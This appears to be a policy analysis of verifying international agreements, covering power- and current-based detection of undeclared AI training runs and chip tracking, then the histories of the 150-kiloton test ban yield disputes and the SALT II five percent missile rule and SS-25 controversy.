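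A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so using the wrong meter could eliminate most of the detector's effectiveness.

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per record, a compliant facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute records. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues therefore convert each record's score into a measure of evidence, multiply these measures together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm only when the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule produced three false alarms.

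That result holds if real facilities behave like the simulated ones. The training model comes from published work, but the researchers had to devise the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured power records. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm, and the detector may flag it repeatedly. Because that error is systematic, accumulating evidence would strengthen the mistaken conclusion.

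The detector also does not measure the size of a run. That might not matter under a total ban on training, but if a limit permits smaller runs, the verifier would still need the ambiguous energy measurements to tell whether the training it had detected was too large.

### Slack in the response to alarms

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, moved the sensor much closer, to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The verifier records the chip's current while it does its declared work, here generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. A program learns from these recordings and then flags any five-second window of current that looks different. It doesn't need recordings of a chip training a model.

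Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows exceeded it in separate recordings of declared work. A new window starts every second, so if 5 percent of windows were also flagged in practice, a verifier who reacted to every flag would react 180 times an hour on one chip.

The monitor starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and ends it after five clear ones in a row. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least three flags in five would be about 0.12 percent, roughly a fortieth of the chance of a flag in a single window. The real reduction is probably smaller, because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds and their errors tend to occur together.

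Unlike a tolerance band, which builds slack into the measurement, this rule builds it into the response. The threshold for each window stays the same, but the verifier lets one or two suspicious windows pass without consequences. This delays detection, but the delay was small in this experiment. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically three seconds after they began. It also caught all of them when Kimpson loosened the rule to two windows out of three or tightened it to five out of five.

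The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. On 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce roughly 11,000 alarms an hour, but this figure is not a reliable forecast. With only one alarm observed, the statistical uncertainty alone ranges from about 300 to 63,000 an hour, even if alarms on different chips are independent. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm came during idle time. It generated text for less than half an hour, with no alarms, which is too short to rule out a rate of six an hour per chip during that work. The experiment also used one small model on one chip, while a commercial data centre runs many kinds of work.

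A rule for individual chips would have to produce very few false alarms. For a site with 100,000 chips to have one false alarm a day, each chip could cause one only every 274 years on average. A verifier would more likely also allow slack across the whole site. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many chips set them off together. Kimpson did not test such a rule.

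Waiting for repeated flags does not help if the recordings of declared work are incomplete. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. In another check, the program had only short recordings from a single day, and it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An operator that forgot to declare a routine task, or changed its software, could set off alarms across a whole site without breaking any rule.

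For this reason, Kimpson treats an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions, not a finding of a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a sequence of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. The verifier can then investigate a particular site or group of employees, ask for more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demand that the party switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Partial penalties are another option. But a verifier that received thousands of alarms an hour could not even send the requests for clarification.

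### How many chips there are

Meters cover only the chips that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips, about 5 percent of the total, without an identified owner.

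If a million chips were all as fast as Nvidia's H100 and worked together at 40 percent utilisation, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. This is an extreme case, because the chips are presumably scattered among many owners.

An outsider may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 percent of the chips. But the project looked only for large sites, and a government with inspectors and intelligence services could find more.

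Satellites become unreliable for detecting data centres below about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. Above that size, a data centre tends to have cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt figure on a single open-source analysis, in which a program recognised every site above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. More effort might lower the figure.

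For some of the proposed limits, 10 megawatts is too coarse. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s pass 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A site with 1,000 of them, which satellites may well miss, passes 10²⁴ in the same time. The same site would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for the buildings that house them. Only a few companies make advanced chips. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so the size of any single building matters less. Tracking works best for new chips. For chips already sold, the verifier has to start with declarations and sales records, and any mistake in that first count carries over into every later one.

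Errors in the chip count and errors in metering can also add up. A party might have some unexplained computing at its declared sites and some more on chips the verifier has never seen, each too small to matter alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests leaving a buffer, for example by having each of the two checks look for violations half as large as the agreement is meant to prevent.

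## The 150-kiloton test limit and its allowance for slight breaches

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar measurement problem with underground nuclear tests. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from ground motion recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited weapons tests to a yield (the energy an explosion releases) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries argued until 1990 about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

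### How the leaders arrived at 150

Negotiators in Moscow wrote the treaty in three to five weeks (recollections differ) and left the yield limit blank. Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet ministries first wanted a quota for each size of explosion, with one or two above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and further quotas for smaller sizes. He says the delegation dropped the idea partly because such an intricate scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

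Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. A former aide to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Timerbaev that the American military wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and that Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed 100, and that Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the US defence secretary would accept nothing lower. The accuracy of the instruments did not decide the number in either account.

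The limit did not take effect until the end of March 1976, and both countries tested larger weapons before then. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later told Congress that these tests had supplied enough data for the next generation of US warheads, and that his laboratory assumed the Soviets had also gathered enough data for theirs. Neither side therefore had a pressing reason to exceed the limit in its early years.

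### "Slight" and "unintended"

The Federation of American Scientists' summary *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* traces the breach allowance to the spring of 1974, when Soviet negotiators raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes". The US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, obtained an oral version that October. In 1976 the two sides agreed on wording that allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, with consultations on request. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it was not part of a general attempt to get around the treaty.

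The understanding gives no number for "slight". A test of 155 kilotons presumably qualifies and one of 300 does not, but 175 is hard to classify. Fred Iklé, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the October version "too loose", and in his 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* he asked for much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. The White House, through Scowcroft, instead instructed Stoessel not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach. The memorandum gives no reason. One advantage of staying vague is that weapons designers might have treated a published figure of, say, 165 kilotons as the new limit.

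The word "unintended" is harder to apply. Scowcroft's memorandum also said that the United States would test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons. If designers aim at exactly 150 and their errors are equally likely to fall on either side, about half of these tests will exceed the limit. Nobody intends any particular breach, but the planners know that breaches will happen. The chance of three or more breaches in a year is 31 percent with four such tests and 66 percent with six. To stay within the allowance, a government would have to limit the number of tests at 150 kilotons or leave a guard band below that yield. The White House evidently saw the problem, because the memorandum also asked for measures to make yields above 150 kilotons less likely.

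The allowance covers errors in the designers' predictions of a test's yield, but the long dispute arose from the other side's estimates of that yield. A country can measure the yield of its own tests to within about 10 percent by analysing the radioactive debris, according to a 1988 report on seismic monitoring by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the 1970s, the other country could estimate the yield only to within a factor of two.

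Only the testing country could therefore detect a slight breach. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, the seismic estimate would exceed 150 kilotons about 61 percent of the time for a 165-kiloton test and 50 percent of the time for a test of exactly 150. The verifier could not tell from a single reading which of the two had taken place.

### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists start with P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first. At each station they calculate a magnitude,

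m = log(A / T) + C,

where A is the height of the largest wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the explosion. The logarithm is to base ten, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit. Stations disagree, because the rock beneath some of them amplifies the waves. Individual readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Correcting for the known quirks of each station brings this down to 0.1 to 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduces it further.

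To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists fit a line to explosions whose yields they know. The US government kept its own constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

log(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × m − 4.95.

A magnitude of 5.7 corresponds to 150 kilotons. Because the scale is logarithmic, a reading that is only 0.1 too high raises the yield estimate by a third, from 150 kilotons to 200.

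The last constant in the formula depends on the rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The mantle beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cooler and absorbs less. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and anyone who uses the Nevada formula there has to first subtract the difference, which seismologists call the magnitude bias.

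The United States had seen the effect in its own 1965 test LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula of the time estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. On Evernden and Marsh's slope, an error of that size corresponds to a bias of about 0.46.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Without correction, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, so the yield is 10^2.80, or about 630 kilotons. If the bias is 0.45, the corrected magnitude is 5.75 and the yield is about 173 kilotons. The table shows how the estimate depends on the correction for these tests and for a magnitude of 5.8, the highest that the Soviets reached just after the limit took effect.

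| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield at magnitude 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.1 | 473 kt | 150 kt |
| 0.2 | 355 kt | 112 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt | 73 kt |
| 0.45 | 173 kt | 55 kt |

Seismologists could estimate the bias without access to the Soviet site. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada, so one formula for them works in most places. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves. They put the bias at 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, a figure that the travel times of P waves also supported. Other seismologists preferred 0.35. The difference of 0.1 changes every yield estimate by a third, but both values are well above the 0.2 that, according to Evernden and Marsh, the US government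 adopted in 1977.

Van der Vink and Paine trace the government's low figure to the scientific review panel of the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests. In 1977 the panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

If the true bias was 0.45, a correction of 0.2 left an error of 0.25, which roughly doubled every estimate. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have appeared to be about 308. To appear within the limit, the Soviets would have had to test at no more than about 73 kilotons, so the cautious correction in effect required a guard band of about half the limit. Soviet planners could hardly have allowed for this, since the American constants were secret. The error was systematic, as it would be if a verifier assumed too high a utilisation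 for a rival's chips.

### What a factor of two means

For a test of 150 kilotons, a factor-of-two uncertainty means 95 percent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half will fall between 118 and 190. Defense Department witnesses described this uncertainty to Congress more alarmingly. They said a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, with 95 percent probability, have an actual yield as high as 300, and they discussed the military value of violations at 300 to 450 kilotons.

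Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of giving an estimate of 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of giving one above 600. A government that plans to cheat can't choose which way the random error will go. If it tests at 200 kilotons, each test has about a 21 percent chance of giving an estimate below 150. The chance that five such tests all look compliant is about 1 in 2,600.

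A single estimate above 150 kilotons still proves little, but the average of many tests is much more informative. If all the error is random, averaging ten tests of the same size shrinks the factor-of-two uncertainty to a factor of about 1.25. That is usually enough to distinguish 200 kilotons from 150. But part of the official factor of two came from uncertainty about the bias, which averaging would not reduce.

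The Nixon and Ford administrations considered it good enough to measure yields to within a factor of two. They thought seismologists would notice a sustained programme of larger tests, and that an occasional undetected one would be of little value to the Soviets. Combining three independent methods, each with an uncertainty of a factor of two, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that by the 1980s the United States could measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 by using several kinds of seismic wave. Calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would reduce this to 1.3, the figure for Nevada.

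### The charge of likely violations

The accusations started within months of the limit taking effect. On 5 August 1976, American officials told the Soviet ambassador in a note that preliminary data indicated two Soviet tests in July might have exceeded 150 kilotons (*Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*). The US government had not yet accepted the need for a bias correction. A magnitude of 5.8 gives 200 kilotons without a correction and 55 with a correction of 0.45, so these tests may have been far below the limit.

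The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviets rejected the complaint. The charge became public under Ronald Reagan, alongside others about missiles. His administration found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated Soviet violations as an established fact.

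In June 1988, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. This is a poor argument, because it would make any country whose tests the United States could not measure well a likely violator.

The rise in Soviet magnitudes after 1976 was better evidence. An increase from 5.8 to 6.2 means a threefold increase in yield, whatever the bias. If the Soviets had tested up to the limit in the first two years, 5.8 corresponded to 150 kilotons, the bias was only 0.1, and the later tests were around 470 kilotons. But this argument depends on a guess about Soviet behaviour. With a bias of 0.35 or 0.45, the early tests were well below the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar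 pattern in the two years before the treaty. It also mentions a suggestion that the Soviets had moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

The report includes estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986. With a bias of 0.35, P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves for the two tests that had them lowered the highest figure to 161 and the average to 150. Evernden and Marsh, who used a larger bias but presumably a different yield curve, put the largest tests at about 175 kilotons. They suspected that details of the seismology explained the excess. So even researchers who rejected the charge differed by about 25 kilotons.

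The Office of Technology Assessment thought it more useful to look at the whole pattern of tests than at individual ones. With a bias below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected, at 90 percent confidence, from a country that complied. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore concluded that the Soviets were observing some yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

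Administration witnesses called the report flawed, but according to van der Vink and Paine they supplied no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it. Van der Vink and Paine's account of the administration's motives is not neutral, since both favoured a complete test ban and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that funded seismic stations in Kazakhstan. A less partisan source, Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, supports the seismology. Ifft, who was deputy head of the US delegation in 1974, writes that British seismologists had corrected better for the hard rock at the Soviet site and arrived at lower yields. Years later, the Americans accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

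### Measuring the tests from close range

The treaty's original protocol included a way to correct the bias. Each side would describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two past or future tests in each geologically distinct area. These yields had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons, and never below 15. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some US senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. The data stayed secret until June 1988, though it might have settled those doubts.

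By then the two governments were negotiating new verification rules. The Reagan administration wanted a method called CORRTEX, in which the verifier lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the verifier can estimate the yield from the speed. The administration claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But an error of one metre in the assumed distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

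In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country tried out its equipment at the other's test site. Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans monitored one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measurements put the American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. This was reasonable, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is compatible with anything from 125 to 212, and Soviet officials could have defended their own tests in the same way.

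The new protocol, which the two sides agreed on in June 1990, kept the limit at 150 kilotons and reduced the measurement error. Each side had to announce its tests in advance. The other side could send inspectors to any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and take close-range measurements of any above 50 kilotons. It could also record specified tests at three seismic stations in the testing country.

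Suppose the verifier accepts a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm against a country that tests at exactly 150 kilotons. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, the alarm level has to be 300 kilotons, which makes the tolerance band as large as the limit. With a factor of 1.3, the alarm level falls to 195 kilotons and the band to 45. A 300-kiloton test would have an even chance of setting off the alarm in the first case and would almost certainly set it off in the second.

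This probably did not require a cable beside every large bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a few close-range measurements would be enough to calibrate the site, after which seismic stations could do the job equally well. Van der Vink and Paine say that some officials liked CORRTEX precisely because it would be useless for policing a complete ban, since a country testing in secret would not give notice. The cable did have the practical advantage of measuring the explosion before the waves had passed through the mantle. This made the old argument about the bias irrelevant, although the verifier still had to know the properties of the rock around the bomb.

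The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the United States is still a party to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The new rules got little use. Soviet scientists monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992, but the Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the protocol because the last one was in October 1990. Earlier in 1990, the Bush administration had dropped "likely violation" from its compliance report and wrote only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

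### Whether either side used the slack

Scowcroft's memorandum shows that the United States planned to test up to the limit. The cluster of large Soviet tests near 150 kilotons and the Livermore statistics both suggest that the Soviet Union did too, though this evidence is indirect.

The evidence that either country went over on purpose is much weaker. The six largest Soviet tests on Sykes's list took place in 1979, 1980, 1981, 1982 and, twice, in 1984. Even if all six were slightly over 150 kilotons, there were never more than two in a year, which is within the allowance. That doesn't show that any breaches were unintended, because a planner could have deliberately held one 160-kiloton test a year and blamed the designers for the excess.

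Evernden and Marsh saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The Soviet Union also offered to let the Americans calibrate its test site. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a country that had been cheating would be unlikely to do this, because calibration improves estimates of past tests as well as future ones. The offer is evidence against a large overrun like the one the Pentagon described, but weaker evidence against an overrun of 5 or 10 percent, which even a calibrated seismic estimate could easily miss.

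Ifft writes that it is still unknown whether the Soviets exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and unclear how often the Americans did so by accident. Since American designers could aim at 150 kilotons, a few accidental breaches seem likely. Ifft's history does not mention either government invoking the allowance. Neither had much reason to, because the other side could not have confidently identified a slight breach and the understanding did not require a country to report one.

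## The five percent rule for new missiles in SALT II and the SS-25 dispute

SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, contained a limit that depended on a comparison between missiles, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a fixed number. Each country could modernise its existing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but a missile that differed from them by more than five percent counted as new, and each side could have only one new type. To apply the rule, a verifier had to measure two missiles, one of which might date from the 1960s.

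### What made a missile new

The rule is in Article IV of the 1979 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* and in the agreed statements that the two leaders signed with it. Neither side could flight-test or deploy a type of ICBM that had not flown by 1 May 1979, except for one new type of light ICBM each. A missile was new if it differed from the existing types in the number of stages or in the kind of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage. It was also new if any one of its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent in either direction.

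Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight, the subject of the later dispute, is roughly the weight of what the missile delivers. The treaty defines it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere), the devices that release and aim them, and the penetration aids, such as decoys, that help them get past missile defences. The definition excludes a device that aims a single reentry vehicle if it can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed.

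The negotiators let both sides lighten their missiles in some ways. A party could fly an old missile with fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids, even if that cut its weight by more than five percent. It could also load less propellant, but only if it reduced the payload at the same time.

The one permitted new type had separate allowances, since designers change a missile while they test it. The number of stages and the propellants had to match those of the first missile launched. The other characteristics could vary until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came earlier, but over the last twelve of those launches, no two values of the same characteristic could differ by more than ten percent. After that, each characteristic had to stay within five percent of the value "established" by then. The text has no formula for this value. If the throw-weight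 had ranged from 100 to 110 units over the twelve launches, the ceiling afterwards would have been 105 units if the established value was 100, or 115.5 if it was 110.

SALT II fixed the baseline for older missiles by date, so a country could not use each modified missile as the baseline for the next. Otherwise, three successive increases of five percent would have added almost 16 percent. But the drafters did not fix the missiles' measurements. The data base that the two countries agreed to maintain listed how many launchers and bombers each side had, without the dimensions or weights of the missiles.

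### Why the negotiators chose five percent

American negotiators wanted numbers in SALT II because vaguer wording had failed in SALT I. The 1972 agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them. The United States announced its own definition, a missile significantly larger than the largest light ICBM then in service, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the Soviets then began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The SS-19 was about 45 percent larger, but it did not break any rule the two sides had agreed on.

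SALT I also allowed silos to grow by "10–15 percent" without specifying what this was a percentage of. Making a silo 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent, and making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the increase to 52 percent. The SALT II negotiators settled on a limit of a 32 percent increase in volume, measured from the silo's size on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later.

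The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) describes how the negotiators reached the missile rule. The Carter administration first tried to ban almost all modifications, including new guidance systems and reentry vehicles. The Soviets objected, and so did the US Defense Department, which was planning reentry vehicles that could manoeuvre. The negotiators therefore allowed such improvements and instead limited changes to a missile's size and weight. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a limit of five percent. Smaller changes would have been hard to detect from aerial photographs and remote monitoring. A percentage also suited missiles of very different sizes, and the two governments could agree on it without revealing their missiles' specifications.

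Each side also wanted room for a particular new missile. The Americans were planning the MX, which would carry several warheads. The Soviets wanted a solid-fuel missile with a single warhead to replace the ageing SS-11, and would have liked to stop the MX. Both governments proposed a complete ban on new types at some point, but never at the same time. They compromised on one new type of light missile each. Most Carter officials believed this let the Americans keep the MX and made the Soviets choose which one to build. Ralph Earle, who led the US delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

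The treaty permitted changes of up to five percent, and designers could use the full amount. One American official expected the Soviets to make "endless, elegant modifications" within the permitted range. Yet the reasoning behind the figure suggests a tolerance band, meaning that a missile was not supposed to change in size and the verifier would overlook differences too small to detect. Because the five percent was available to designers, a missile that really was five percent heavier had no margin left for the verifier's measurement error.

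After the two sides had agreed on the rule, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed restricting only increases. This would have allowed any number of smaller missiles, and American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted a loophole for a second new type. The final text restricted changes in both directions, with exceptions for lighter payloads.

### The SS-24, the SS-25 and the SS-13

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union tested a missile with several warheads from its range at Plesetsk. It told the United States that this missile, which Americans called the SS-24, was its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested a different missile, the SS-25, from the same range. The SS-25 had three stages, solid fuel and a single warhead, and a truck could carry it. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said it was a modernised SS-13.

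The Soviets first tested the SS-13 in 1965. Like the SS-25, it had three stages and solid fuel, but its motor and guidance system gave so much trouble that they deployed only 60. The claim did not require the SS-25 to have descended from the SS-13, because a missile counted as a modification if it matched any existing type closely enough. Everard quotes the analyst Gloria Duffy on this point in *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on how the two governments handled such disputes.

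The Soviets could therefore pick the baseline, and they picked a missile that the Americans had measured badly. Surveillance had been less effective in the mid-1960s, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight. It had better data on newer missiles, but the rule did not let it choose the baseline. The Federation thought the negotiators should have listed the missiles that each side could modernise. The treaty already banned one missile by name, the SS-16, a successor to the SS-13.

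In March 1983, after a review by several agencies, Ronald Reagan said that it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. His administration's January 1984 report called the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the new-type rule, and officials conceded that they knew too little about the SS-13 to make the charge directly. But the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a directive that Reagan issued in February, cites "convincing evidence" from two years of tests and calls the SS-25 a prohibited second new type.

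More tests of the SS-25 would have reduced the random error in estimates of its throw-weight, but they could not show what an SS-13 weighed, a gap that officials had admitted a year earlier. American intelligence may also have learned something new about the SS-13, but the directive does not mention it.

The published estimates differed, but they were far above five percent. Everard reports an American estimate that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the SS-13's. In 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the excess at 50 percent, according to the Washington Post.

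Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied at a press conference on 4 June 1986, disputing which parts the Americans had counted toward throw-weight more than the accuracy of their measurements. He said that they had left the SS-13's penetration aids and the device that guided its warhead out of its throw-weight. By Everard's account, he also objected that they had included a package of test instruments in the SS-25's throw-weight, although the deployed missile would not carry it.

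### How wrong the baseline would have to be

Like the EU's one-third rule for modified models, the five percent rule compares two estimates, and both can be wrong. Suppose the verifier's estimate of each missile's throw-weight has a standard deviation of 15 percent and the errors are independent. The ratio of the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 21 percent. If the missiles were identical, the verifier would find a difference of more than five percent about four times in five. To reduce such mistakes to one in twenty, it would need estimates with a standard deviation of less than 2 percent.

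The verifier could add a tolerance band. With the same errors, the alarm level would have to be about 49 percent above the estimated baseline to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent for a missile that really was five percent heavier. The rule would then hardly restrict modernisation. Even if the verifier knew the new missile's throw-weight perfectly, the 15 percent error in the baseline would still require an alarm level about 34 percent above that estimate. Targets for cutting emissions relative to a past year have the same weakness, because any error in that year's figure remains in every later comparison.

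A five percent rule cannot settle a close case under these conditions, but the American estimates were not close. An excess of 50 percent would be just above the alarm level in the example, and 90 percent would be far above it. Everard cites Stanford researchers who reached a similar conclusion from the real evidence. They saw some overlap between the two ranges of error, which left a small chance that the SS-25 was within the permitted five percent.

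The Soviet claim could be correct only if the American figure for the SS-13 was much too low, by the amounts shown in the table. The last column assumes that test instruments made up a tenth of the SS-25's measured throw-weight, a share chosen because it would also resolve a related charge about the warhead's weight.

| American estimate of the SS-25's excess throw-weight | Increase needed in the SS-13 figure if the SS-25 figure was right | Increase needed if a tenth of the SS-25 figure was test instruments |
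|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 63% |

Random error alone would rarely produce gaps this large, but leaving out whole components could. The Federation of American Scientists notes that on most Soviet and American missiles the reentry vehicles make up only about half of the throw-weight. The rest is guidance, propellant, penetration aids and the "bus", the last section of the missile, which aims and releases the warheads. If the Americans had counted little more than the reentry vehicle on the SS-13, and the missile carried a typical amount of other equipment, its true throw-weight could have been almost twice their figure.

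One weakness of this explanation is that the SS-13, according to the same report, had no bus, so it probably carried less of this equipment than most missiles. The Soviets could have answered this objection by giving the weight of the guidance device and describing the penetration aids, which the Americans said they had never detected, but they did neither. The Americans therefore had no way to check the claim. Moscow generally refused to disclose such figures, so withholding them here does not prove that the claim was false.

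### The rule on warhead weight

The administration also charged that even if the SS-25 counted as an existing type of ICBM, it broke another rule. If an existing type carried a single reentry vehicle and a device to aim it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The negotiators wanted to stop a party from fielding single-warhead missiles with spare capacity and quickly adding more warheads later.

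To check this rule, the verifier had to compare two weights on the same missile and didn't need to know anything about the SS-13. That may explain why the 1984 report called the breach of this rule a violation, but the new-type breach only a probable one. The rule applied only to types that had flown by May 1979, so the two charges were alternatives. The SS-25 was either a second new type or an existing type with too light a warhead.

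The evidence for the fallback charge was much closer to the 50 percent limit. Early American estimates put the reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight, and Everard gives about 45 percent. If the true throw-weight was a tenth lower than estimated, a share of 45 percent becomes 50 percent, and the missile complies.

Soviet officials insisted that the warhead's real share of the throw-weight was above half. The Federation reports that they implied they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the reentry vehicle. This would help with the warhead rule but make the new-type problem worse, because a heavier reentry vehicle would increase the throw-weight. Suppose the SS-13's throw-weight was 100 units and the SS-25 tested at 150, of which the package made up 67.5 and everything else 82.5. A real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 82.5 units to meet the warhead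 rule, which would raise the deployed missile's throw-weight to at least 165. Akhromeyev's later explanation, as Everard describes it, avoids this problem, because removing extra instruments lowers the throw-weight and raises the warhead's share.

An overrun of this size probably had little military value. Two reentry vehicles at 45 percent each would leave only 10 percent of the throw-weight for the bus and other equipment, which took up 55 percent on the missile as tested. Duffy doubted that the Soviets had a bus light enough, and also thought the extra throw-weight contributed little to the SS-25's importance, which came mainly from its mobility.

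### Encrypted test data

Both sides estimated missile weights partly from telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. A Soviet missile typically used 40 to 60 channels, and the Soviets had encrypted some of them since the mid-1970s. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty. According to the Washington Post, American negotiators admitted at the time that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

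A more precise clause would have required the Americans to reveal which signals they could intercept and use. The same problem came up in the dispute, when Washington complained about encryption and the Soviets asked which channels it needed. Washington would not say, because a list would have shown the Soviets how American monitoring worked and what to hide.

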